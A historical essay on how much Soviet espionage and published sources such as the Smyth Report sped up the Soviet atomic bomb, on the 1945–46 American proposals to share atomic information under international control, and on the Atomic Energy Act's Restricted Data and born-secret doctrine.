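The Smyth Report's main value to Moscow may have been that it could be shared widely. Beria and Kurchatov probably knew much of the general plan already, but they could not tell their own engineers without exposing their agents. Once the War Department had published a similar account in the report, laboratory heads could give the translation to thousands of new staff without making them sign anything, and engineers at different plants could discuss it with each other.

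They could also compare it with the stolen papers. Ethan Pollock, reviewing Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn* in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011), says that the intelligence from America was useful only once experts had properly combined it with open sources.

Some Soviet scientists disliked relying on foreign work. Pyotr Kapitsa, a physicist on the committee that ran the project, wrote to Stalin in late 1945 that Beria was like a conductor who could not read the score. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Kapitsa also seems to have objected to following Western ideas so slavishly. Stalin removed Kapitsa from his posts, and the physicist spent seven years more or less under house arrest.

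### Estimates of the time saved

In November 1950, ten months after Fuchs confessed, Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, gave an early estimate that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years. The Wanganui Chronicle's *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950) reports the estimate, which Dean gave in an interview with an American magazine. He argued from what Fuchs knew, saying that only about 150 people in the United States would know how to make the bomb and that Fuchs "knew all about it". Fuchs could therefore have helped a great deal, but Dean had little idea how far Soviet scientists would have got without him.

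Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy published *Soviet Atomic Espionage* in April 1951. Time's *Worse Than Murder* quotes the committee's judgement that Fuchs had "accomplished greater damage than any other spy" in history, and had affected the safety of more people. This judgement of harm depends on how dangerous the members thought a Soviet bomb was and how much sooner they thought it had arrived because of him.

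Later estimates fall within Dean's range. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, repeat a common view that Fuchs's information brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by one or perhaps two years. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 1994 that all the Western spies together may have saved the Soviets about two years, "according to some estimates". Neither source explains where its number came from, and both may be passing on guesses from the early 1950s.

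The estimates also measure different things. If Fuchs alone saved two years and all the spies together saved two years, the others saved no additional time. That is possible because several agents could supply the same information. Fuchs and Hall both reported the problem with plutonium, so if the FBI had caught either of them in 1944, Moscow would still have had the warning. Losing one agent could therefore have delayed the Soviet bomb very little, even if the agents together saved a lot of time.

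Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet Union had built up a strong physics community in the 1920s and 1930s, and that its physicists could use the intelligence and could have carried on without it, "though I think more slowly". He had interviewed Khariton, Flerov and other participants, and had seen many of the Soviet documents released since. Carr calls Fuchs's contribution decisive and quotes Khariton, who wrote that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs. Neither Holloway nor Carr gives a number for the time saved. Khariton is a better witness than Dean because he had seen stolen material and had to build a bomb with it, but even he could not know how long the work would have taken without it.

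Gordin thinks people overrate the spies. He accepts that the warning about plutonium was crucial, but he argues that most of what the project needed was publicly available, and that far more people could use it than could use the spies' information. He told a Carnegie Council audience that the Soviets would probably have taken "not much longer" to build a bomb with public information alone.

Barton Bernstein, another of the reviewers in Schweber and colleagues, objects that nobody really knows how much the Smyth Report sped up the Soviet bomb, or exactly how it helped, because large parts of the story are still secret. The objection is fair, but it also applies to the stolen documents. Gordin compares the two sources by how much information each supplied and how many people saw it, and neither measures the time saved. The warning about plutonium, which fits in a sentence, may have saved more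 time than several chapters of the Smyth Report.

In his reply to the reviewers, Gordin says that he resists counterfactual reasoning and avoids it in the book. But anyone who says that a source mattered less than people think needs some idea of what would have happened without it. Gordin gives such an idea in his remark to the Carnegie Council. It may well be right, but like Dean, he offers no calculation for it.

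### American forecasts and the Soviet timetable

Estimating how much time the spies saved requires knowing when the Soviets would have built the bomb without them. American officials had been trying to work this out since 1945 with little evidence. Their own project had taken about three and a half years, and the German one had never produced a bomb. Gordin found forecasts of two years, twenty years, forty years and never.

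A forecaster had to guess how hard the engineering was, how good Soviet scientists were, how rare uranium was, how much the spies had taken and when the work had begun. The start date alone could change the forecast by years. Stalin had ordered a small research project in September 1942 and the crash programme in August 1945, so a forecast of "five years" could mean 1947 or 1950. The Soviet bomb took nearly seven years from the first date, or almost exactly four from the second.

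Groves's estimate of twenty years for a Soviet bomb varied. Bernstein notes in Schweber and colleagues that between September and November 1945 Groves also said ten years, five to twenty, and fifteen to twenty. Bernstein thinks Groves underestimated Soviet mathematicians and physicists. Gordin replies that a higher opinion of the physicists would not have changed Groves's estimate much, given his view of the engineering.

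Better intelligence might have helped, but Truman had abolished the wartime intelligence agency in September 1945, the CIA was not created until two years later, and no Western agent was working inside the Soviet Union. In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson summarises Vince Houghton's argument that the Americans had done much better against Germany because Groves controlled the whole effort.

By 1949 most forecasters were saying five to ten years for a Soviet bomb, which Gordin calls a compromise that nobody could justify. That September, weeks after the Soviet test, the CIA still predicted that the Soviets could not have a bomb before 1951.

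This may explain some of the estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviets. If the CIA expected a bomb in 1951 and the Soviets tested one in 1949, people could have attributed the two-year difference to espionage, especially since Fuchs confessed four months after Truman announced the test. Dean did not say that he reasoned this way, but anyone who did was mistaking an error in the forecast for the effect of espionage.

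Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, first set a target of 1947, but Beria had to write to Stalin that the project could not meet it. Even with the stolen documents, the Smyth Report and an almost unlimited budget, the project took about two years longer than Kurchatov had promised.

### Uranium and the critical path

Much of the delay came from the shortage of fissile material. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. It knew of undeveloped deposits in Central Asia and a mine in Czechoslovakia that would not produce very much. It did not learn of the very large deposits in the Erzgebirge, in the Soviet zone of Germany, until 1946. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that more than 600,000 people were working on the project by 1951, and about half of them were prospecting for or mining uranium.

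A project's critical path is the chain of tasks that determines the earliest date it can finish. If a builder is waiting for bricks, a faster architect won't get the house finished sooner. Similarly, information that speeds up the design of a bomb brings the first test forward only if the project would otherwise have been waiting for the design.

Suppose that enough fissile material is ready after M months and a working design after D months. The first test can then take place after M or D months, whichever is greater. If stolen information shortens the design work by S months, the counterfactual time gained is

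G = max(M, D) − max(M, D − S).

If the design would have been ready before the material even without spies, G is zero. Otherwise, G is the smaller of S and D − M. The table shows times in months from August 1945. It is based on the assumptions that spies save two years of design work and that the material is ready at month 48, when the Soviets actually tested. The design times are invented.

| Design ready without spies | Design ready with spies | Material ready | Test without spies | Test with spies | Time gained |
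|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 18 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 0 |
| 54 | 30 | 48 | 54 | 48 | 6 |
| 66 | 42 | 48 | 66 | 48 | 18 |
| 78 | 54 | 48 | 78 | 54 | 24 |

So saving two years of laboratory work could have brought the bomb forward by up to two years, or not at all. Dean and the others may have correctly estimated how much work was saved but misjudged how much sooner the Soviets got the bomb as a result.

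The benefit of information about the plants is limited in the same way. If Smyth's outline let engineers finish a reactor in 24 months instead of 36, but the uranium to load it arrived only in month 33, they could start the reactor only three months sooner.

Several facts suggest that Soviet scientists were waiting for fissile material. The bomb they tested in August 1949 was the only one they had, as one would expect if the design was ready and they used their first sufficient batch of plutonium. Holloway says the first bomb would have been of the simpler type if they had obtained enriched uranium earlier (they got none until 1951), so the available material determined which bomb they built as well as when they built it.

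During the war Kurchatov asked the Americans for several tons of uranium compounds through Lend-Lease, the programme that supplied the Allies. Groves worried that a refusal would reveal the American project, although Stalin already knew about it. He sent a thousand pounds of uranium salts and a little metal, which helped Kurchatov with his experiments. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that this saved a year in building the experimental reactor. That equals Dean's lower figure for the time Fuchs saved, but for the reason just given, the find did not necessarily bring the bomb forward by a year.

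Besides their difficulties with ore, the Soviets had problems with plutonium production that forced them to shut down their first production reactor for a year. A better ore supply would not have prevented the shutdown.

The warning about plutonium is harder to fit into this argument. Designers can work while others produce the material, but only if they know what to design. Without Fuchs and Hall, the Soviets might have planned a simple plutonium bomb, discovered the problem when their first samples arrived, and only then started on implosion. If the samples came in month 36 and the new design took another 24 months, the first test would have slipped from month 48 to month 60. The spies would have saved the Soviets a year, even though uranium was scarce. Soviet physicists might have suspected the problem sooner, since it comes from the spontaneous splitting of nuclei, which Flerov and Petrzhak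 had discovered in uranium.

The date by which the Soviet Union could obtain uranium was not really fixed either. Holloway points out that Soviet prospectors found uranium once it became a priority. If Moscow had started looking in 1942, the ore might have arrived years sooner, if the war had allowed it. Information that persuades a government to start early can therefore bring the whole timetable forward, and a shortage of uranium does not limit this gain in the same way. Hiroshima persuaded Stalin to act in 1945. The MAUD report might have done so in 1941 if Beria had believed it and the Germans had been further from Moscow.

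Nobody knows how long the Soviets would have taken to design the bomb without the spies, or how long they had a finished design before they had the plutonium to build it. On the evidence so far, the spies seem more likely to have saved them between several months and a year and a half than two years, with much of that coming from the one warning about plutonium. But nobody can rule out two years.

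### The dispute over the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light nuclei fuse, and can be far more powerful. In April 1946 Fuchs attended a secret conference at Los Alamos on the Super, an early version of the idea that Edward Teller had been developing. Fuchs left for Britain two months later. He told his British interrogator that a Soviet agent asked him in 1947 about "the tritium bomb". The wording surprised him and made him think Moscow had other sources. In 1948 he passed on an account of the conference discussions.

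Beria's officials set up two groups to study the hydrogen bomb. Zeldovich's group received Fuchs's information. Igor Tamm's group did not, but one of its members, the young Andrei Sakharov, came up with a different design. The Soviets tested it in August 1953, and Holloway has found no evidence that intelligence played any part in the design. The explosion was strong, but much weaker than the American one of November 1952. A committee under Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, examined the fallout and concluded that the device was not a true hydrogen bomb.

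Hirsch and Mathews obtained a secret history that Bethe had written in 1952. In January 1950, four days after Fuchs signed his confession, Truman ordered work on the Super to continue. Within months, calculations at Los Alamos showed that nearly every important assumption of 1946 had been wrong and that the Super would not work. In early 1951 Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found another approach, by what Bethe called a series of accidents. Bethe thought a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information must have failed as the American one had, after wasting a lot of effort. If he was right, the Americans stood to gain from letting Moscow have that information.

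The Soviets nevertheless tested a Teller–Ulam bomb in November 1955. Hirsch and Mathews argue that the Soviets may have learned the principle from the fallout of the first American test, three years earlier, because competent scientists could find traces of it in the debris. Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer had worried about this, and Bush had urged the Secretary of State to postpone the test. Bethe said that British scientists had found the principle this way, in Soviet debris supplied by the Americans, and had then needed about three years to build a bomb. He thought the Soviets had probably done the same, but admitted he could not prove it. Hirsch and Mathews also admit that nobody knew whether the Soviets had used the debris.

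Holloway, who has since seen Soviet records, says they did not. After the 1952 test, Soviet officials were not sure it had been thermonuclear, and they had no figure for its power. By spring 1954 they had aircraft collecting debris from the next American tests and could tell that these were thermonuclear, but according to Holloway they did not work out the design from the samples. In November 1955 Kurchatov, Khariton and two senior officials wrote to the Soviet leadership to arrange their own test of a new principle. They said they did not know whether the Americans had thought of it, but supposed they had, given the size of the American explosions.

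The letter is good evidence against the fallout theory. The people who wrote it had little reason to hide a foreign source from leaders who had relied on foreign sources for years. The letter doesn't rule out that someone in the project took a hint from the debris, but Hirsch and Mathews had shown only that the information was available, and Holloway's documents suggest that the Soviets found the principle themselves.

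American actions still influenced the Soviet timetable. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended going ahead with a hydrogen bomb, but Beria was busy with the first atomic test and did nothing. At the start of February 1950, the *New York Times* reported Truman's decision to build a hydrogen bomb. Beria then asked Kurchatov and others for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of the month.

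## Proposals to share atomic information with the Soviet Union, 1945–46

While the Soviet government relied on agents and published books for information, several people inside the American project wanted to give it some directly, in exchange for commitments about how it would use atomic energy.

Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, made the first serious attempt in 1944, when he took his case to Churchill and Roosevelt in person. He first asked them only to tell Stalin that the project existed, without technical details, before the bomb was ready and while the three countries were still allies. This was a smaller request than the later plans for an international authority, with which Hatz groups his appeals. The two leaders turned him down that September. They wrote in the record of their talk, a copy of which Churchill enclosed in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary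 of War (Stimson)*, that the suggestion of informing the world, with a view to international control, "is not accepted". Stalin already knew of the bomb from his agents, so he would have learned only that his allies were willing to tell him.

In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, wrote the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945), usually called the Franck Report. They expected secrecy to protect the United States for only a few years. They thought every great power had reason to want an agreement and that only mutual distrust prevented one. They argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would damage trust further, and proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island instead.

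The committee also thought that if agreement on controls was unlikely, even a demonstration of the bomb might be a mistake, because other countries would start later and work by guesswork as long as they did not know that the "thing does work". Its advice on revealing that fact therefore depended on whether the countries that learned it would accept controls. The committee did not trust signed agreements alone, and wanted inspectors to ration uranium ore or keep account of every pound mined.

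### Stimson's change of mind

Stimson at first wanted the Soviet Union to change internally before the United States shared any atomic information with it. In July 1945, he gave Truman a paper at Potsdam in which he doubted that any system of control would make sharing safe until Russia put its proposed constitution into effect. He dropped this condition two months later, arguing in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* and its cover letter (Stimson, 1945) that the Soviets would resent a demand for internal change so much that it would make an agreement less likely.

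Stimson proposed approaching Moscow directly after talks with the British. The United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and would impound its existing bombs if all three countries agreed not to use one without the others' consent. They might also exchange the benefits of future commercial uses. Stimson wanted to keep smaller nations out at first because he thought the Soviets would not take a general conference seriously. Patterson, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, supported the plan and noted that it would not reveal how to make the weapon.

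Stimson admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith and that the Soviets might get the bomb a little sooner as a result. He thought it mattered far less whether they took four years or twenty to build it than whether they were willing partners when they succeeded. He also thought that withholding information would itself speed up Soviet work, because the Soviets would become more suspicious and work harder if the Americans negotiated with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip".

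Stimson's best-known sentence is the maxim that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". The maxim is weak support for a policy towards Stalin, and the memorandum does not discuss inspection. But the argument about Soviet effort does not depend on the maxim, and it fits fairly well with the crash programme that Stalin had ordered three weeks earlier.

### The cabinet and the meaning of "secret"

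Truman put the proposal to his cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson said that they had no secret to give away, because the secret would give itself away. Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, asked whether the United States would give everything and receive nothing. Truman replied that they were considering only an exchange of scientific knowledge, not industrial knowledge.

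The Department of Energy's history describes the cabinet as unenthusiastic, but the notes suggest that it was divided: six people agreed with Stimson outright, three wanted to keep the secret, and three asked for more time. John Snyder, who was among those asking for more time, thought that approaching the Soviet Union might help the United States find out how far it could depend on other nations.

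When Truman asked for written views, Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, called secrecy futile and dangerous, according to the archive summary in *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023). He expected Moscow to react badly if it was excluded from joint work with Britain and Canada. He recommended a gradual exchange of scientific information and a mutual renunciation of weapons work, with inspection. But he advised that the first approach to Moscow should disclose nothing substantial beyond what was already public.

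Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, went further and endorsed a free exchange of scientific information among all the United Nations, according to the summary of his letter in *Pages 76-78* (2023), from the same files. He attributed this proposal to Stimson, but Stimson had proposed a narrower arrangement with Moscow first. Wallace thought no substantial scientific secret kept other nations from building the bomb, so closer exchange would give away little and might gain the United States a true friend in Russia.

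James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy, considered the bomb "the property of the American people", which officials could not give away without public approval. He advised Truman to wait and, failing that, to take the question to the UN Security Council, according to *Pages 67-68* (2023). Time's *Historical Notes Civilian Casualty* reports that Forrestal's diary described Wallace as "completely, everlastingly and wholeheartedly" in favour of giving the bomb to the Russians. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret* also relayed a *New York Times* report that Wallace had proposed revealing the bomb's secret to Russia.

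Forrestal's description is unfair to Wallace's letter, which is about science. But anyone who thought the secret was mostly science might not have distinguished between sharing the science and sharing the secret. The public probably did not either. In polls that September, about 70 per cent of people and more than 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets.

Secretary of State James Byrnes raised a more serious objection at a meeting in October. According to State Department minutes, he said that cooperation depended on free inspection at all times. American representatives could not travel freely even in Romania and Bulgaria, so he doubted that inspectors could do so in Soviet Russia. Stimson hoped that trust would make commitments reliable, but Byrnes saw no way to check whether the Soviets were keeping them.

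### Science first, industry after safeguards

A week before the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, came to Washington in November, Byrnes asked Vannevar Bush for a policy. Bush proposed three stages. First, all nations would open their research laboratories to foreign scientists. If that went well, they would exchange practical information, including on industrial uses, and set up an inspection system. Last, they would agree to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. The Americans could see how other nations behaved at each stage before risking anything more valuable.

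Byrnes asked what would happen to American bombs in the meantime. Bush and Groves suggested that production of fissile material could continue, but that at a suitable point the President could announce that the United States would stop making bombs and store the material in bars. According to advice in the State Department's files, the United States could then not use the material without warning, which was an advantage because it would remove the threat of sudden attack. The announcement would also have given the Soviets an American commitment to judge.

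On 15 November 1945, Truman, Attlee and King issued a declaration, largely drafted by Bush, offering to exchange basic scientific information with any nation that would do the same. They would withhold detailed information on industrial applications until there were effective and enforceable safeguards, reasoning that making bombs and producing power require largely the same methods, so a country that learned to do one would be well on the way to doing the other.

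The declaration distinguished between scientific and industrial information, as Truman had in cabinet, but added a condition for sharing each. A country could receive scientific information if it shared its own, and industrial information if it accepted controls that would work even if it later changed its mind. The declaration also called for a United Nations commission to draw up those controls, and the Soviet Union agreed to one in Moscow in December. But the delegates could hardly design safeguards for industrial plants until someone explained to them how the plants worked.

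### The disclosure stages of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report

In January 1946 Byrnes appointed a committee under Acheson, with Bush, Conant, Groves and the lawyer John McCloy, to prepare an American position. The committee gave the work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium, the dangerous plants and the stockpiles. Nations would keep the research and minor uses that could not lead quickly to a bomb.

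Acheson's committee identified at least four points at which the Americans would have to disclose something. The consultants explained what each required.

| Point reached | What the United States would tell | What could still wait |
|---|---|---|
| Talks at the United Nations and ratification | Theory and general description, enough to judge whether the plan could work | Almost all know-how |
| The Authority comes into being | Most of the remaining science, and everything bearing on raw materials | Production methods and the construction of the bomb |
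| The Authority is ready for industrial production | The technology and know-how of the plants | The construction of the bomb |
| The Authority takes over research on explosives | The construction of the bomb | – |

For the first stage, the delegates needed to understand the peaceful uses of atomic energy, the safeguards and the alternatives, and to know enough to recognise that the Americans had withheld nothing relevant. Byrnes had noted that the resolution creating the UN commission did not oblige the United States to supply any information. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* answered, in its section on the transition, that the commission could not begin its work without such information.

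They compared what the delegates needed to know with the list from the Tolman Committee, the wartime laboratory heads who had advised on declassification. Many of the facts the delegates needed were already public. The committee had recommended publishing the rest, some at once and some eventually, even without international control.

They accepted that theory alone would help a rival drop unworkable alternatives, settle some design features earlier and carry out steps in parallel. They declined to estimate the time saved, which might be nothing or a year or so, because it depended on the rival's plans and existing knowledge. Acheson's committee did give an estimate. It calculated that a well-equipped nation that could otherwise build a bomb in five years might save as much as a year, while a slower programme would save no appreciable time. The committee seriously doubted that any nation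 besides Britain and Canada could build one in five years. The Soviet Union took less than four years, with help from its spies. The first stage would probably have saved Moscow less than a year.

The later stages mattered more, and for those the consultants relied on physical control. The Authority would begin by controlling raw materials. Plants would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so the Americans would be in a favourable position if the plan collapsed. Once the plan was complete, a government could break it only by seizing plants, which would warn everyone else. The consultants accepted that a nation acting in bad faith could use the first disclosures to speed up its own programme, but they considered this a risk of any workable international control. They also warned that the Authority might never start working if the Americans released information too cautiously.

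### Baruch's plan and the Soviet answer

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Baruch kept the Authority but added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union relied on its veto because it expected to lose most votes in the United Nations. The United States would also keep its bombs until the controls were working. Baruch was not solely responsible for this, since Acheson's committee had left the date for ending American bomb production to a later decision.

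Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed reversing the order, so that nations would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones before discussing controls. The Soviets objected to losing the veto and to foreign inspection and ownership of their industry.

The timetable for disclosure was also less generous than it seemed in Washington. The Authority would have started by surveying raw materials, with every member required to contribute what it knew, so Moscow would have had to reveal its uranium deposits before the Americans explained how to run a plant. This was a large concession to ask for, because the Soviet programme was short of ore. In December the commission approved the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Department of Energy calls it "a dead letter by early 1947".

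Historians disagree about whether better terms would have helped. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, treat the first postwar years as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. In Hatz's summary, they attribute the decline in support for international control to Cold War tensions, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, think the Soviets rejected the plan because they saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable. Barton Bernstein has argued that neither government would take the risks the other required. David Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb whatever the Americans offered.

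Holloway is probably right about Stalin in 1946, when thousands of people were already working on the bomb. That doesn't show that an offer was a mistake, because an unsuccessful one would have cost little. Suppose that making the offer brings the Soviet bomb forward by g months if it fails, and that it has a probability p of producing an agreement that delays the bomb by T months. Counting only time, the offer is worth making if

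p > g / (g + T).

If the first stage saved Moscow 12 months (g), the committee's upper figure, and the delay (T) were ten years, an invented figure, the chance of success would have to exceed about 9 per cent. If the first stage saved only three months, the threshold would fall to about 2.4 per cent. The calculation leaves out the worse case, in which a government signs, collects the later information and then cheats. The Authority's control of ore and plants was meant to limit that danger.

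The plan required the Americans to make the first disclosures before the Soviets had committed themselves to anything. The argument for these disclosures was that they would help a rival little, and the Tolman Committee had been willing to publish the same facts without any agreement. From the second stage on, the plan depended on the recipient's commitments, since a government that had handed over its uranium could do much less harm with what it learned. No commitment ever took effect, so nobody found out whether such commitments could make it safe to share more.

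## What the Atomic Energy Act made secret, and how it was released

While diplomats argued over what to tell the Soviet Union, the US Army had to decide what its own scientists could publish. The Manhattan Project had treated everything about atomic energy as secret during the war, so its staff had needed no rules for separating dangerous information from harmless information. By late 1945 the project had hundreds of thousands of documents, many containing work on ordinary chemistry, medicine or instruments that other researchers could have used.

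### The Tolman Committee

Richard Tolman's committee first met in Pasadena on 13 November 1945 and sent General Groves its first report four days later. Its members were senior scientists from the project, including Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence. Quist's *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* reproduces the criteria they drew up, eight for releasing a piece of information and three against.

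Six of the eight reasons for releasing information were that it would advance science or technology, whether general, non-military nuclear, or military nuclear. The other two were that outsiders already knew most of it, or could easily get it through theory or minor experiments. The reasons against release were that it would endanger American military security, weaken the American position in international discussions, or endanger patents.

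The committee counted military progress as a reason to publish because American weapons scientists also learn from what they can read. The criterion about international discussions treated information as something to bargain with, as the declaration by Truman, Attlee and King did that same week. The members considered adding "information that cannot be kept secret" to the reasons for release, but decided not to. They may have thought that a secret bound to come out in three years was still worth keeping until then. None of the criteria mentioned who would receive the information.

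The committee then sorted the project's subjects into three classes, which *Declassifying Classified Information* quotes in full.

| Class | What it contained | When to release it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Basic science with little direct bearing on production or weapons | At once |
| II | Science and technology of great value to research or peaceful industry, but also useful for production or weapons | Depending on how likely and how close war seemed |
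| III | Facts of immediate military use and little scientific value, such as the number of bombs | After a real reduction in the threat of atomic war |

Most of the difficult decisions were in Class II. The members did not believe that hiding scientific information could help national security in the long term. If war was likely within five or ten years, they thought there were probably good reasons to control much of it closely, but that such control "would weaken us disastrously for the future", perhaps twenty years later.

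These two judgements are consistent if secrecy delays a rival once but slows a country's own research every year. Suppose it delays the rival by D years and costs the country a fraction f of each year's progress. After t years, secrecy has changed the country's lead by

D − f × t.

If D is two years and f is 15 per cent, the country is six months better off after ten years but a year worse off after twenty. Both figures are invented, and the committee gave none. If f is only 5 per cent, the country stays better off for forty years, so the committee's conclusion depended heavily on the value of f, which nobody had measured.

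President Truman approved the policy, and Groves's staff issued the first declassification guide on 30 March 1946. They reviewed documents one at a time:

1. The director of the laboratory or company that produced the document checked that it could be released and that this would not harm the government's patents.
2. The director sent it to a Responsible Reviewer, a scientist who knew the field and compared it with the guide.
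3. If the two disagreed, a Senior Responsible Reviewer decided.
4. If they agreed, the declassification officer at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made the final decision.

The committee had warned that the complete guide would give its reader an overall picture of the project, so the Army divided the guide into six parts and gave each reviewer only those he needed. At first the Army refused to publish anything that the guide did not list as releasable. Several scientists complained that the committee had meant to leave details to the reviewers, and the reviewers were soon allowed to decide them.

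In August 1946 the four Senior Responsible Reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature" could not be kept classified for long, and that trying to for even a year or two was bad for the nation. They went further than Tolman's committee, which had accepted secrecy for five or ten years. But the declassification system was slow and had released only about 500 documents by the end of the year. OSTI notes that many scientists outside the project dismissed this as insignificant, although the reviewers had also spent much of their time writing detailed guides.

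### Restricted Data

Congress was meanwhile writing a law to replace the Army's wartime rules. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, of December 1945, would have left "basic scientific information" free and restricted only "related technical information". Truman had relied on much the same distinction in cabinet that September, but a witness told the senators that the two kinds of information "run into one another in indescribable confusion". McMahon's committee dropped the distinction, and early in 1946 the news of Soviet spying in Canada and the United States strengthened those who wanted tighter control. The committee changed the title of the relevant section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

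The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which Truman signed on 1 August, created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, or the use of that material to produce power. Data left the category only when the new five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission determined that it could be published "without adversely affecting the common defense and security". The Act placed the common defense and security above every other aim of the law, including public welfare and world peace.

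Even this was too liberal for many in the House of Representatives, who suspected a plot to give the bomb to the Soviet Union. They proposed requiring a unanimous vote of the Commission for every release and keeping the Army in control for five more years. The bill survived one motion to send it back to committee by only nine votes.

Congress told the Commission to encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, because progress depends on free exchange and criticism. But it also barred the Commission from exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with any other nation, including Britain, until Congress declared that international safeguards were working.

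Under present law, the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes it a crime to pass on such data with intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage to a foreign nation. It is a lesser offence to pass it on with only reason to believe that it will be used in one of those ways. Under *Receipt of Restricted Data*, anyone who acquires the data with either intent can go to prison for life. When the U.S. Congress rewrote the law in 1954, it included separate offences for tampering with Restricted Data and for disclosing it, as well as a section on injunctions, the court orders that can stop someone before they act.

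Ordinary government information becomes classified only when an official authorized under the president's executive orders decides that a particular item qualifies. Quist explains that Restricted Data needs no such decision, because anything that fits the definition is in the category from the moment it originates. The definition also covers data that the government neither owns nor paid for.

### The born-secret reading

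Lawyers and officials later called this reading "born secret" or "born classified". The Commission assumed it from the start, though it used neither phrase. It had little reason to think about private inventors, because nearly everyone who knew anything about atomic energy worked for the government or one of its contractors and had already agreed to follow the rules.

In July 1947 the Attorney General, Tom Clark, advised the Commission on whether the law applied to people outside its programme. He saw "considerable indication" that Congress had meant to cover all atomic development, whoever sponsored it. But he admitted that applying the law to private work raised difficulties, and suggested that Congress could remove any doubt by adding a few words such as "whatever the source of origin". The Commission passed his letter to its oversight committee in Congress, but Congress did not act on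 it.

In March 1950 the Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article by Hans Bethe on the hydrogen bomb. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 copies it had already printed.

The question became urgent in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Commission officials feared that a country could run centrifuges cheaply in a plant small enough to hide. But private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, so keeping American firms out would have left them behind. The Commission decided to issue permits. In April 1961 it added that a company had to follow its security rules whether or not it wanted access to the Commission's own data.

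By 1964 Commission officials were willing to state the interpretation behind this openly. A draft regulation applied to information that "is generated by any person", even one who had never worked in a government atomic programme. The officials avoided the question of whether this took away a private inventor's property. They had considered simply banning private people from sharing or receiving centrifuge data, but rejected the idea because it would have raised that question too directly. Later in the decade the Commission asked four companies with permits to stop their centrifuge research, and all four did.

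The officials had a good argument, since Congress had written "all data" and made no exception for private work. But Clark had thought the wording unclear enough to need amending, and Congress had rewritten the whole law in 1954 without taking up his suggestion. For more than thirty years no court had to choose between these views, because everyone the government approached complied.

Even the government has not applied the born-secret reading everywhere. Researchers can work openly on new ways of enriching uranium until a method shows a reasonable potential to separate useful quantities, so Quist says this information becomes classified only at "adolescence". Under rules issued in 1998, privately produced information can be classified as Restricted Data only if the Secretary of Energy or the deputy personally decides so in writing. A Secretary first did so in June 2001, for an enrichment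 method that uses lasers.

### Tests for release, before and after 1954

The 1946 release standard was hard to meet because almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. James Beckerley, the Commission's second director of classification, found it difficult to conclude that a release would have no adverse effect. In 1950 the Commission described more practical rules. It would keep weapons information secret, release basic science unless it was directly related to weapons, and exchange nothing on industrial uses with other countries. For everything else, it asked whether release would help the American programme more than "the atomic energy program of a potential enemy".

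Unlike Tolman's criteria, this test took a recipient into account. It also allowed a release that helped an enemy somewhat, provided it helped the Americans more, so the Commission seems to have read "adversely affecting" as referring to the net effect. But the test compared only the American and Soviet programmes, and a fact that would do little for either might have greatly helped a third country that was just beginning.

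The Commission also did not always consider what other countries could already read. In March 1947 it told reviewers that, on certain topics, they could not use anything released abroad after 30 March 1946 as authority to declassify. This made some sense, because a foreign article may be wrong and an American release would confirm a correct one. But American secrecy could not have delayed readers who already trusted the foreign article.

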